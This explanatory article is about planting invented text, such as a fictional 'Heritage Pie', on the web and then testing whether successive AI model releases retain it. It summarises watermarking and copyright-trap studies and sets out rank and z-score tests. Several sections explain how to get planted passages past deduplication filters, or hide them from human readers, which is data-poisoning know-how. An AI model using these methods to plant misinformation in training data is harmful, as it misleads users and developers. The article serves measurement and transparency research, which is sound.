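# Measuring whether planted text persists across successive AI model releases

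## What persistence means and how published text reaches a model

Planted text is text that someone puts online to check later whether AI language models have learned it. These models learn to predict the next word from huge collections of text, much of it gathered from the web. Developers keep releasing new models, and a text may show up in one release but not the next, or only in a later one, so the check also involves comparing releases.

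Suppose that in 2023 somebody publishes a few web pages about Heritage Pie, an invented dessert that the pages say comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. Over the next three years, the same person asks each new release (a model version that a developer makes available under its own name or date) where Heritage Pie comes from. The 2024 model answers Argentina, the 2025 model answers France, and the 2026 model answers Argentina again. Several quite different histories would produce these answers, including one in which the models learned the pages, forgot them and learned them again.

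Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented the pie for *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*. They added passages about it directly to the training data of their own models instead of publishing them on the web. Their paper is now online and includes the pie's country, so newer models could learn about the pie from the paper. Anyone repeating the experiment therefore needs to invent a different one.

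### From web page to answer

First, a program called a crawler has to find the pages by following links, and save copies of them. No later step can recover a page that the crawler never fetched (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*). Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that collects 2–3 billion URLs a month. Common Crawl leaves out anything behind a login, including much social media (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). It also uses a measure of how well linked a site is to decide which sites to crawl and how deeply, so a new site that nothing links to is presumably at a disadvantage. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, estimates that each crawl in the study left tens of millions of high-quality pages unfetched, although Common Crawl already had their addresses.

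Filtering comes next. The Allen Institute for AI releases its Olmo models together with their training data, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* how many web documents remained after each step.

| Step in preparing Olmo 3's web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to 31 December 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
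| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling for the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Dividing the bottom row by the top one gives a survival rate of just over 1%. This understates the odds because the top row counts captures, so a page that Common Crawl visited forty times is counted forty times.

The rule-based filters drop spam sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages not in English. The last rule would have removed the page about the pie, an Argentine dessert, if its author had written it in Spanish.

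Naive planting fails at deduplication. If someone posts the same description on thirty sites, exact matching keeps only one copy. It also keeps only one of the monthly captures of an unchanged page, so a page gains no weight by staying up for years. Cui and colleagues tested standard filters on a sample of 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Exact matching removed roughly half of 25 identical passages of about 100 tokens each. All 25 differently worded passages about the Heritage Pie got through, because the longest phrase they shared was "The Heritage Pie is a".

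A classifier then scores each remaining page for quality. Ettinger and colleagues favoured high-scoring pages when they sampled the final mix and repeated the best ones up to seven times, so a page that survives deduplication may still be left out or appear several times. Classifiers of this kind score only the text, so being on a respectable website doesn't raise a page's score. The website could matter earlier, though, when crawlers select pages to fetch. Ostendorff finds that about half of the variation in quality scores lies between sites, and proposes that crawlers sample three pages per site and fetch more only where those score well. Under such a policy, a crawler might never fetch a planted page on a site made up mostly of low-quality pages.

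Pretraining uses the remaining text to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, a little with each batch so that the model predicts the text better. This produces the base model, which can continue text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. A few pages among trillions of tokens may have too small an effect to measure, and the effect weakens as the rest of the data grows while the number of copies stays the same, which is usually called dilution.

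Whether the pages could have reached a model depends on its training cutoff, the date after which little or no text entered the pretraining data. The cutoff tends to be well before the release. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model released in April 2026 with Common Crawl data up to October 2025. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 and was trained on web data that stopped at the end of 2024. A developer's stated cutoff is better read as the latest of several, because some sources may stop earlier. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, and its collection of research papers in LaTeX dates from April 2023.

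Post-training is all training after pretraining, including instruction tuning (training on examples of questions and good answers) and reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own output). It can weaken the trace or change how readily the model answers questions about obscure things. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 pie passages and then instruction-tuned it, its preference for the true facts over randomly altered ones shrank only slightly. However, they tuned it with one pass over a single trivia dataset, which is much less post-training than a commercial chatbot gets.

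Many deployed products let the model fetch web pages while it answers (retrieval), so a model that never trained on the pages can still answer "Argentina." Retrieval can also hide what a model retained from training. The model might search for the pie, find the pages gone, and answer that no such dish exists.

### In the data, in the model, in the answer

The question "Does the model have my text?" therefore combines three questions: whether the text was in the training data, whether the model retains it, and whether the model produces it in use.

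Outsiders can rarely check the training data directly. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the leading models of 30 developers as of September 2024, looking for enough published information to judge whether public test questions had been in the training data. They found it for nine models, only four of which had open training data that anyone could search for planted text. For the others, outsiders have to rely on the model's behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of what was in the training data.

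Text can be in a model's training data without tests of the finished model detecting any trace of it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models with inserted passages, biographies and test questions, controlling how often each one appeared and when. In one set of runs, with 1-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, they confined the insertions to one part of training. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of them, although copies saved during training indicated that it had learned and then forgotten them.

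How much a model seems to retain also depends on how retention is measured. One measure is loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Loss distinguished seen from unseen passages at four copies, while verbatim recall, the ability to reproduce a passage word for word, showed a difference only from sixteen copies. They call their measurements lower bounds on what the models had memorised. Finding no trace of planted text likewise doesn't show that a model retained none of it.

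The gap between retaining and producing is just as wide. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the study gave it the original passage up to the crucial word, then had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, the study asked plain questions without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (where is X from, and what comes from there). OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, could not recall 25–33% of them.

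Those storage figures are probably a poor guide to the pie, since facts in Wikipedia tend to appear all over the web. The recall figures are more worrying, because popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall, and facts about a dish that exists on five web pages are extremely rare. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents a more extreme gap. For 7.2% of questions, a model ranked a correct answer above every wrong candidate but failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) summarises other studies that recovered the right answer from a model's internal states while its output was wrong. So the pages may have affected the 2025 model even when it answers "France".

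A model can also answer correctly without having retained the planted pages. If the answer is a country, such as Argentina, the model will sometimes guess it. Calderon and colleagues found a small share of facts that models got right with reasoning switched on, even though the storage test had not detected them. They attributed this to inference from other facts, educated guessing, or storage that their test had missed.

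Even genuine retention does not show that the planted page itself was in the training data, because the data may have contained a copy or a quotation instead. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for canary strings, which are unique random strings that authors place in documents so that developers can filter those documents out or others can detect training on them. People sometimes quote the string on its own, so a model can repeat it without having been trained on the document it was supposed to mark.

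### How a later release comes to carry the same text

Suppose the 2024 and 2026 models both really learned about the pie. The text could have reached the 2026 model because a crawler fetched the pages again, the developer reused an old archive, its training continued from the 2024 model's weights, or it trained on text that an older model wrote.

A page can be crawled again only if it is still online and the crawler returns to it. Paris and colleagues found that a simple model fits Common Crawl well: about 40% of domains appear in every crawl, while the rest come and go. Individual pages persist less reliably. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) studied 15 half-yearly crawls of German university sites. They estimate that each crawl caught about 46% of the pages within its reach and that about 73% of URLs survived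 from one year to the next. At that rate, half are gone after 2.2 years and roughly 39% remain after three. University sites may well be more stable than the kind of blog where someone posts an invented recipe.

Text can reach a new model even after its page has been deleted, because developers train on archived crawls. *CuraWeb* (2026) presents a training corpus built from Common Crawl snapshots of 2013 to 2024, so a page that was crawled in 2023 and deleted in 2024 can still enter a model trained on that corpus in 2026. Developers also reuse existing datasets. *Gaperon* (2025) describes models whose English web text comes from an existing corpus, and the laboratory that made Olmo 3 reused the entire mathematics portion (10.7 billion tokens) of a dataset it had made for Olmo 2.

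Continuing from old weights is different because the new release need not be trained on the text again. For example, Ettinger and colleagues produced Olmo 3.1 Think by giving the Olmo 3 Think line more reinforcement learning, with no second round of pretraining. Anything the base model had learned about a pie could carry over to the new release. The reasoning and chat versions of Olmo 3 at a given size also start from the same base model, so finding the pie in both would be evidence that it was learned only once.

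The last route is text written by an older model. Developers include some of it on purpose. Olmo 3's later training data, for example, includes mathematical web pages rewritten by another developer's model, Qwen3, and reasoning traces from models such as Google's Gemini. Web crawls also collect model-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses Common Crawl to study model-written pages partly because developers train new models on filtered text from this archive. For the pie recipe to reach a new model this way, an older model would have to mention it to somebody who then posted the answer, or a developer would have to give the recipe page to a rewriting model. Both seem unlikely for five obscure pages, but not for text that many people discuss. A rewritten copy would keep the detail about Argentina but lose the original wording, so a question about the content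 could succeed where a test of verbatim recall fails.

When a developer pretrains a release afresh, its weights start as random numbers, so it inherits nothing through them from earlier releases. Olmo 3's base models went through their own pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both turned out to carry some planted text, the text or a copy of it must have been in the training data for each. It would be wrong to say that such a model "still remembers" the pie, because it learned about the pie for the first time. Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a release was pretrained afresh, since Olmo 3 was but Olmo 3.1 Think, which followed Olmo 3 Think, was not.

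### Persistence as a quantity

Planted text persists if it is detectable above withheld controls in both an earlier and a later model release. A withheld control is a string or fact made by the same random procedure as the planted one but never published. A single invented dish is not enough for this comparison. A planter could instead invent forty dishes, assign each a country at random, publish twenty, withhold the other twenty, and ask every release about all forty.

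For a release *r*, let *p*<sub>r</sub> be the detection rate for the published dishes, that is, the share that the model gets right, and let *q*<sub>r</sub> be the rate for the withheld ones. The signal is the excess:

*E*<sub>r</sub> = *p*<sub>r</sub> − *q*<sub>r</sub>

The text persists from release 1 to release 2 if *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> are both above zero by more than luck would explain, and the ratio *E*<sub>2</sub>/*E*<sub>1</sub> gives the share of the signal that is left. To put made-up numbers on it: if the 2024 model gets 12 of the 20 published dishes right and 1 of the 20 withheld ones, its excess is 0.55. If the 2026 model gets 8 and 1, its excess is 0.35, or about 64% of the earlier value. (With a small *E*<sub>1</sub> the ratio jumps around too much to be worth quoting.)

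The controls have to be given to every release because guessing also changes between releases. A newer model may be better at guessing a dish's country from its name, and without *q*<sub>r</sub> that improvement would be mistaken for memory. The score measures only the model's answers, so a fall from 0.55 to 0.35 could mean that fewer of the pages were in the training data, that they made up a smaller share of a larger training set, or that the new model is worse at recalling what it has stored.

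A simple before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish between the four ways. If the developer has documented that the 2026 model was trained from scratch, that rules out inherited weights, but a new crawl, an old archive or a model-written copy could each still produce the same 8 out of 20. To separate those three, researchers need to treat some dishes differently, such as by deleting the pages for half of them before the later model's training cutoff.

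## Choosing what to plant and how much of it

Instead of invented dishes, a planter can publish random strings of characters or ordinary-looking passages repeated many times, as researchers have done. The choice affects how many pages the planter needs, whether a developer's filters remove them, and whether anyone can run the test through a chat window.

Every kind of planted text should include a part chosen at random. If a planter assigns a dish to Argentina because its name sounds Argentine, a model may guess Argentina for the same reason, and the guess will look like memory. If the country is chosen at random, the dish's name gives no clue to it. Random draws also supply the withheld controls.

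### Random strings

The simplest thing to plant is a string of random characters. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, proposed that a copyright holder draw such a string, append it to every document in a collection, and then publish the collection. To test a model later, the holder compares its loss on that string with its loss on many other strings from the same random procedure. (The canary string in BIG-bench, a public set of test questions for language models, is also a random string.)

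In this 2024 study, Wei and colleagues first trained small models on 100 million tokens. The signal grew as they put the string into more documents, but grew little beyond about 200. For the same number of documents, longer strings gave a stronger signal because the loss is averaged over the string. An average over more characters varies less between random strings, so an unusually low loss stands out more.

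Wei and colleagues' most useful estimate for anyone planting text is that they could reliably detect a hash in BLOOM once it occurred at least 90 times in the training data. A hash is a random-looking string that a program computes from a piece of data. BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters, which they didn't train, but most of its training data is public. Part of that data comes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where posts often contain hashes, and they treated these hashes as if somebody had planted them.

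Results varied a lot around that figure. One 128-character hash gave an extremely strong signal after 12 occurrences, while the 32-character ones needed more than 100. Two of the long hashes gave weak signals despite occurring often, and each was repeated many times within a single document. Spreading ninety copies across ninety pages is therefore probably better than putting them all on one.

BLOOM was trained on only about 340 billion tokens, a small fraction of Olmo 3's training data. More data dilutes the string, although a bigger model can make up for it. When Wei and colleagues kept the number of marked documents at 256 and added more training data, a 70-million-parameter model predicted the string less and less well, while a 410-million-parameter model hardly changed.

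They also tried a version that readers can't see. Some letters have lookalikes elsewhere in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. For each word in the collection, they randomly chose which letters to swap for their lookalikes, which breaks common words into rare tokens. The signal was about as strong as with a 20-character random string. It weakened when several people marked their own documents this way, because each word has only a few possible misspellings and the model had soon seen most of them. A developer who converts lookalikes back to ordinary letters would erase the mark.

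The main drawback of both versions for studying commercial chatbots is that the test needs the probability that the model gives to each token, and a chat window shows only text. The tester would have to get the model to recite the string, and verbatim recall usually takes more copies than a difference in loss does. The signal also might not survive post-training. Wei and colleagues left that question open, and Cui and colleagues mention earlier work in which post-training damaged a model's memory of random strings more than its memory of facts.

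### Repeated passages

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps so that they could recognise copies. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to training data. They used Meta's Llama 2 to generate passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, then inserted each passage between 1 and 1,000 times at random positions in a public-domain book. The books became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens.

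Their measure is the AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random passage from the training data as more likely to have been in training than a random withheld passage. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results below come from a test that compares CroissantLLM's loss on a passage with Llama 2's.

| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
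| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Even in the best case, the test gets about one comparison in four wrong. That case takes a thousand copies of a 100-token passage, or 100,000 tokens, which is slightly more than the average book in the study. Training went over all the data twice, including these copies.

The figures of 90 copies for BLOOM and 1,000 for CroissantLLM aren't directly comparable because the two studies measured detection differently. BLOOM's lower figure may also reflect differences between the models, since BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on roughly an eighth as much text. Meeus and colleagues also put all the copies of a passage in one book, which may have made the passage harder to detect, since BLOOM hashes concentrated in one document gave weak signals.

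Less predictable passages were easier to detect. Among the 100-token passages with a thousand copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for those most predictable to Llama 2 to about 0.8 for the least predictable. The signal was still detectable after the researchers rounded the model's weights, which developers often do to make a model cheaper to run. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the best AUC from 0.748 to 0.697.

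Deduplication is a bigger threat. Filters that compare whole pages leave a repeated passage alone if the pages around it differ, but some developers, including Olmo 3's, also remove repeated passages. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tried to get around this by changing a few words in each copy. They gave CroissantLLM further training on 100 books, each with ten versions of a 100-token passage. With four tokens changed per version, the AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy. (These values are higher than those in the table because the whole training set was only 8.7 million tokens.)

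The position of the changes matters for filtering because passage-level filters often search for runs of at least 50 identical tokens. The longest run that two versions shared averaged 61 tokens when the four changes were at random positions and 41 when they were evenly spaced. With even spacing, the AUC was still 0.86.

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much altered copies of a passage add to a model's memory of the original, using four other small models. A copy with a tenth of its tokens changed contributed 60–65% as much as an exact copy, while one with half of them changed contributed only 13–19%. Preserving the meaning when replacing tokens helped only slightly, and paraphrases worked mainly through the words they happened to share with the original. A planter who wants to test one particular passage should therefore change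 just enough words to get past the filter.

As with random strings, the test needs token probabilities. A planter who has only a chat window would have to rely on the model reciting the passage.

### Fictional entities

A fictional entity avoids this problem because the tester can ask about it directly. The Heritage Pie came from a procedure that other planters can repeat. Cui and colleagues start with a type of thing, such as a food, a garment or a building, from FrameNet, a database of word meanings. One model invents a name and lists 50 plausible values for each attribute. They then draw one value per attribute at random and have another model write documents that mention all the drawn values. The Heritage Pie is a dessert whose attributes are a country, a protein, a vegetable and a fruit, and the random draw gave it pheasant and okra. With 50 values for each of the four attributes, the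 procedure can produce 6.25 million different pies.

To see how many documents a model needs, the researchers trained models from scratch using Pythia-160M, a small research design with 160 million parameters. The training data was 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus varying numbers of documents about the pie. They then compared each model's loss on a statement of the pie's true attributes with its loss on 1,000 statements with randomly chosen attributes. The result is a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the loss on the true statement and the average loss on the others. A lower score means the model remembered the true attributes better.

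The pie became detectable at every document length tested once 256 or more documents were inserted, less than 0.1% of the training data. Longer documents needed fewer copies, but length stopped mattering when there were many documents. It also made little difference whether the pie had its own documents or only a passage in documents about something else. Three other inventions (a garment, an artwork and a building) varied a lot in strength when there were few documents, but all became clearly detectable with more.

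Describing more attributes also strengthened the signal. Cui and colleagues think the extra detail makes the pie more distinctive and so easier to memorise, but part of the effect may be statistical. If the model remembers every attribute equally well and the attributes vary independently, going from one attribute to four quadruples the model's total advantage on the true statement but only doubles the random variation among the controls. The z-score would then double even if the model remembered no single attribute better. The extra attributes are still useful to a planter, since three more add a few words per page and provide three more questions to ask.

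Varying the wording weakened the signal somewhat. Identical documents gave the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases, separately written documents, and documents in different styles such as news stories and forum threads. The gap narrowed as the number of documents increased. Shilov and colleagues found that thorough rewording destroys most of a copy's value, but they tested memory of a 100-token passage. Learning a fact about the pie requires only a few words to recur, and every document contains "Heritage Pie" and "Argentina" regardless of how the rest is worded.

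With up to 256 documents, models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters recalled the pie better than the smallest model, but with more documents they did worse, perhaps because models of that size need more than 100 million tokens of training. Increasing the training data to a billion tokens weakened the signal, as expected from dilution.

The most realistic test used 1,000 pie documents and OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. Cui and colleagues trained it further on the pie documents mixed with 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The z-score was −5.4 before instruction tuning and −4.6 after it, both far beyond the −1.7 required for detection. They then asked the tuned model about each attribute 100 times, as a user without access to token probabilities would have to. On average, 76.5% of the answers contained the right attribute, far more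 than for randomly chosen attributes.

That is good evidence that a model can learn an invented dish from web-style documents and answer questions about it after some instruction tuning. It is much weaker evidence that a real planter would succeed. The pie made up at least half a percent of the extra training data, which came right at the end of training, so the model had little time to forget it. On the open web, the same 1,000 documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens. The experiment also involved only one pie, so it doesn't show how often planting works. Asking about that pie 100 times only measures how consistently the model answers.

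### What the filters catch

In their filter test, Cui and colleagues found that exact matching caught identical passages but missed the varied ones about the pie. It also missed ten copies of a 10-character random string, because the string was far too short for it to detect.

A second filter looked for pairs of whole documents with a similarity above 0.8 and found none. The most similar pair of pages about the pie scored 0.48. Pages that shared a random string scored at most 0.29, and pages that shared a passage scored at most 0.63, because most of the text on those pages was different.

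The third filter was one that a developer might build to remove planted text on purpose. For every short run of words, Cui and colleagues counted how often it occurred and measured how surprising another model found it. The random strings and the identical passages stood well apart from ordinary text, so a simple classifier could have picked them out. The passages about the pie looked like everything else. (A developer who knew the name of the pie could of course search for it and delete every page.)

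The comparison favors random strings because it used very short ones, only ten characters long. In their experiments with larger datasets, Wei and colleagues used strings of length 80, which are long enough to be caught by a filter that looks for 50 identical tokens. A planter who uses a longer string to get a clearer signal also makes it easier to remove. The comparison also left out quality classifiers, which may be the greatest threat to the pie text, since a page about a pheasant dessert can be unique and still get a low score.

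### Checking that nobody knows the answer already

An invented dish is useful only if models can't answer questions about it without being trained on the planted text. They may be able to if a name already belongs to a real café or an attribute is easy to guess. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) show how to check for this in *FictionalQA*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent events, write about them as news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and social media feeds, and write questions about each document.

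They then had GPT-4o answer every question twice, first without the document and then with it. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only questions that it could not answer without the document. The second round exposes bad questions. If a model can read the page about the pie and still can't name the country, the question is unclear or the page never gives the answer.

Before training, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also gave models the beginning of each document, and the models could almost never produce its last 50 tokens. During training, the models learned to complete the documents they trained on, but their success rate on held-out documents stayed near zero.

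A planter can do much the same before publishing anything, by searching the web for all forty names and asking several existing releases about each dish. If a model gets one right, the planter should drop that dish, whether it was meant to be published or kept as a control. A later model could still guess better, so the controls are still necessary.

Some results in *FictionalQA* suggest that the models had learned what the invented documents were like in general, as well as individual facts. A model that has read twenty pages about invented dishes may similarly become better at guessing the attributes of a twenty-first. This improvement should affect the published dishes and the withheld controls alike, and so cancel out, if both come from the same prompts and lists, but it may not if the planter writes the controls later with a different model.

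In the study, models improved least at answering questions when they trained on structured lists of the invented facts, and did better after training on the varied documents. Someone who plans to test models by asking questions in a chat window therefore has a reason to publish varied prose, which is also less likely to be removed by deduplication.

### How many pages

None of these studies shows how many pages a planter needs for a commercial model. *SIGIL* (June 2026) reports 36,000 trials, but they are simulations, so they don't show this either. The 90 occurrences in BLOOM are a reasonable starting point, but that figure applies to hashes, a test that uses token probabilities, and a much smaller training set than is now usual.

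Not every page online will reach the training data. If a crawl catches 46% of the pages within its reach, as Paris and colleagues estimated for German university sites, then getting 90 pages into one crawl requires about 200 pages online. Filtering then removes some of the 90. Five pages per dish would almost certainly be too few.

Nobody knows how many pages are enough, so a planter might try more than one number. Of twenty published dishes, ten could get 20 pages each and the other ten 200 each, or 2,200 in total. If a model knows only the dishes with 200 pages, the threshold probably lies between 20 and 200. If the dishes were assigned to the two groups at random, guessing would also be unlikely to explain the difference. It would be wise to spread each dish's pages over several unrelated sites, so that a low quality score or a block on crawlers at one site doesn't exclude them all.

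### Harmless subjects, labels and disclosure

Putting thousands of pages of invented facts on the web can mislead people, including those who only hear the facts from a chatbot. Shilov and colleagues note that someone could use the same technique to plant targeted misinformation. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk but judge that the benefits of the research outweigh it.

The easiest precaution is to choose a subject where a false belief does no harm. Believing in an invented Argentine pheasant pie, for example, is unlikely to hurt anyone. An invented disease, such as bixonimania, could mislead a person with real symptoms, and an invented scandal could damage a real person who shares a name with someone in the story. Even recipes need some care, because ingredients drawn at random from a carelessly made list could include a poisonous mushroom. Cui and colleagues checked 200 of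 their generated documents and found no harmful content.

Some researchers would hide the text. Meeus and colleagues put a passage in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, Common Crawl's crawler software, still collected it. Cui and colleagues recommend hiding the text and argue that this affects only scrapers who shouldn't be taking the data. That argument may suit a publisher protecting copyrighted work, but it doesn't suit a planter who wants crawlers to visit. A chatbot can also repeat hidden text in an answer, and the reader can't tell that it was meant to be hidden.

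A planter studying persistence has little reason to hide anything, so each page can carry a visible note that the dish is invented. The note should be short and its wording should vary, because an exact-match filter may remove a long, identical note and leave the false claim without its warning. It should also be in the main text, because crawlers' text extraction often drops footers and sidebars. A model that has learned from labelled pages may reply that the dish doesn't exist, which is a good answer. To find out whether the model knows more, the tester can ask which country the invented dish is supposed to come from, and use the same wording for the withheld dishes. Before putting the pages online, the planter can also train a small open model on versions with and without the note to see whether it weakens the trace.

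The planter has to wait until after testing the last model to publish the full list, because publishing it earlier would spoil the test for the withheld dishes, as the published paper did for the Heritage Pie. But readers also need some assurance that the planter didn't pick the controls after seeing the answers. The planter can provide this by computing a hash of the full list and publishing the hash at the start. Once the list is released, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the list hasn't changed.

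Fictional entities are the obvious choice for a planter who can only use a chat window. Random strings are easier to make and may need fewer copies, so they are still a good option for open models that provide token probabilities.

| | Random strings | Repeated passages | Fictional entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make them | Draw characters at random and add the same string to every page | Have a model generate a passage, then repeat it exactly or with a few words changed | Invent a name, draw attributes at random, and have a model write varied pages |
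| Copies needed in experiments | About 90 occurrences in BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters | 1,000 copies of 100 tokens for an AUC of 0.75 in a model with 1.3 billion parameters | 256 documents among 100 million tokens, in models with 160 million parameters |
| Filters that remove them | Exact matching if the string is long; a deliberate search for odd text | Exact matching unless the wording varies; a deliberate search for odd text | None of the three that Cui and colleagues tried; they did not test quality classifiers |
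| Test through a chat window | Only if the model can recite the string | Only if the model can recite the passage | Yes, by asking about the attributes |

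## Testing one model against withheld controls

Suppose a new model answers "Argentina" when a tester asks where an invented dish comes from. To interpret that answer, the tester needs to know how often a model that wasn't trained on the planted text would give it too. Retraining the model without the text would measure this directly, but an outsider can't retrain a commercial model. If the planter chose the country at random, the tester can instead calculate the chance of a match.

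### Why the draw has to be random

The planter writes down 20 countries, has a computer pick one at random for each dish, and publishes only that one. The other 19 are withheld controls because each was as likely to be picked as the published one.

A model that wasn't exposed to the pages may still have strong leanings. It might associate pheasant with France, or answer "Italy" to every question about food. These leanings don't help, because the computer picked each dish's country at random. Any country on the list has a 1-in-20 chance of being correct, and a country that isn't on the list is always wrong. Over 40 dishes, such a model gets at most two right on average.

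*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this, provided that every option is equally likely to be picked and that a model that didn't train on the planted text is independent of the pick.

It's easy to break the first condition by accident. A planter who asks a chatbot for a "random" country will probably get one it names often, and later chatbots may often name the same ones. The published text and its alternatives must also come from the same procedure. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) criticise earlier tests that compared human-written text with a machine-written paraphrase. On four of five datasets, a classifier that looked only at which words occurred told the two apart (AUC above 0.8). It did no better than chance when both versions were paraphrases that a model had written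 in the same way.

The second condition fails if the planted fact spreads to other pages. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained without her books would still assign the real name a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages about them. So, as with quoted canary strings, a positive test doesn't show that the planter's own page was in the training data.

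Planters can check the whole procedure with dishes they invent but never publish. The countries assigned to these dishes appear only in the planter's files, so if a model does much better than chance on them, the scoring may be too generous or the files may have leaked. Rastogi and colleagues ran a similar check by testing a model for marked texts that they had held back from its training. On each of the six datasets, chance alone would have produced a result at least as strong more than 5% of the time, so the test gave no false alarms at the 5% level.

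### From the draw to the first question

The steps go in this order:

1. Draw the values. The options shouldn't overlap, because a list with both Scotland and the United Kingdom makes some answers impossible to score.
2. Record and time-stamp the draw. The record should contain every drawn value, the unpublished dishes, the exact questions, the scoring rules and the threshold for a positive result. The planter then publishes a hash of the record on a page that somebody else dates, for example by having a web archive save it.
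3. Question existing models.
4. Publish the pages.
5. Question later models, using the same prompts and settings.

The record should also include a long random string that the planter keeps secret until the end. Without it, anyone could hash every possible version of a short record and see which one matches.

Writing down the rules in advance keeps the planter from choosing, perhaps unconsciously, the rules that give the best result. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) chose the settings of their test in advance for this reason in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

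In the third step, an existing model should get about two of 40 dishes right by luck. A much higher score suggests a mistake, which the planter can still fix because nothing is online yet. Dropping the dishes that a model gets right, as recommended earlier, slightly raises the chance rate for the remaining dishes. The correct country for each is one of the 19 that the model didn't name for that dish, so a later model that guesses differently has a 1-in-19 chance of getting it right.

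### The rank test

The most direct test needs the model's loss on sentences that the tester supplies. The tester completes "The Heritage Pie is from" with each of *N* countries on the list and sorts them from lowest loss to highest. If the planted country comes *k*-th, then:

*p* = *k*/*N*

This p-value is the probability that a model that never met the text would rank the planted country at least that high. The proof is short. Whatever order the model puts the countries in, only *k* of them can be in the first *k* places, so a random draw has a *k*/*N* chance of picking one of those. (If several countries tie, the planted one should take the worst of the tied places.)

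With 50 countries, first place gives a p-value of 0.02 and third place gives 0.06. A single attribute of a single dish can't give a p-value below 0.02, however well the model has memorized it.

The tester can avoid this limit by ranking whole descriptions. With several attributes there are too many combinations to score, so the tester draws a random sample of *m* alternatives. If *b* of them have a loss no higher than the planted description's, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1), a correction that Oren and colleagues also use. With 999 alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

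In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) measure memorisation by *exposure*, which is log<sub>2</sub> *N* − log<sub>2</sub> *k*. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the rank test's p-value, so an exposure of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001.

A planter with many dishes can combine their ranks. *RepoMark* (2025) does this for computer code by creating several equivalent versions of each file, publishing one at random, and later adding up the ranks of the published versions. For 40 dishes with 20 possible countries each, a model that was not trained on the pages should give the planted countries an average rank of 10.5. The ranks would then add up to 420 on average, with a standard deviation of about 36. A total of 360 or less, equivalent to an average rank of 9 or better, would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The test can therefore detect memorization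 that improves the planted countries' ranks by only 1.5 places on average, which is much too little to change the model's answers.

Rastogi and colleagues show how much combining evidence from many texts can help. They had a model paraphrase each question in four public test sets several times, then published one version and kept the others private. They further trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included each published question once. For each question, they compared how well the trained model predicted the public version with its average for the private ones. They averaged over several private versions because a model sometimes happens to predict one version better than the others. The p-values ranged from about 0.000007 to 0.0007. Standard membership inference methods, which judge texts one at a time, did no better than guessing.

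### The z-score

The rank test ignores how far the planted item is ahead of the others. The z-score that Cui and colleagues use measures this distance:

*z* = (*L*<sub>planted</sub> − *μ*)/*σ*

*L*<sub>planted</sub> is the loss on the planted fact, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the 1,000 control facts. If the planted fact has a loss of 2.1 and the controls average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the z-score is −3.2.

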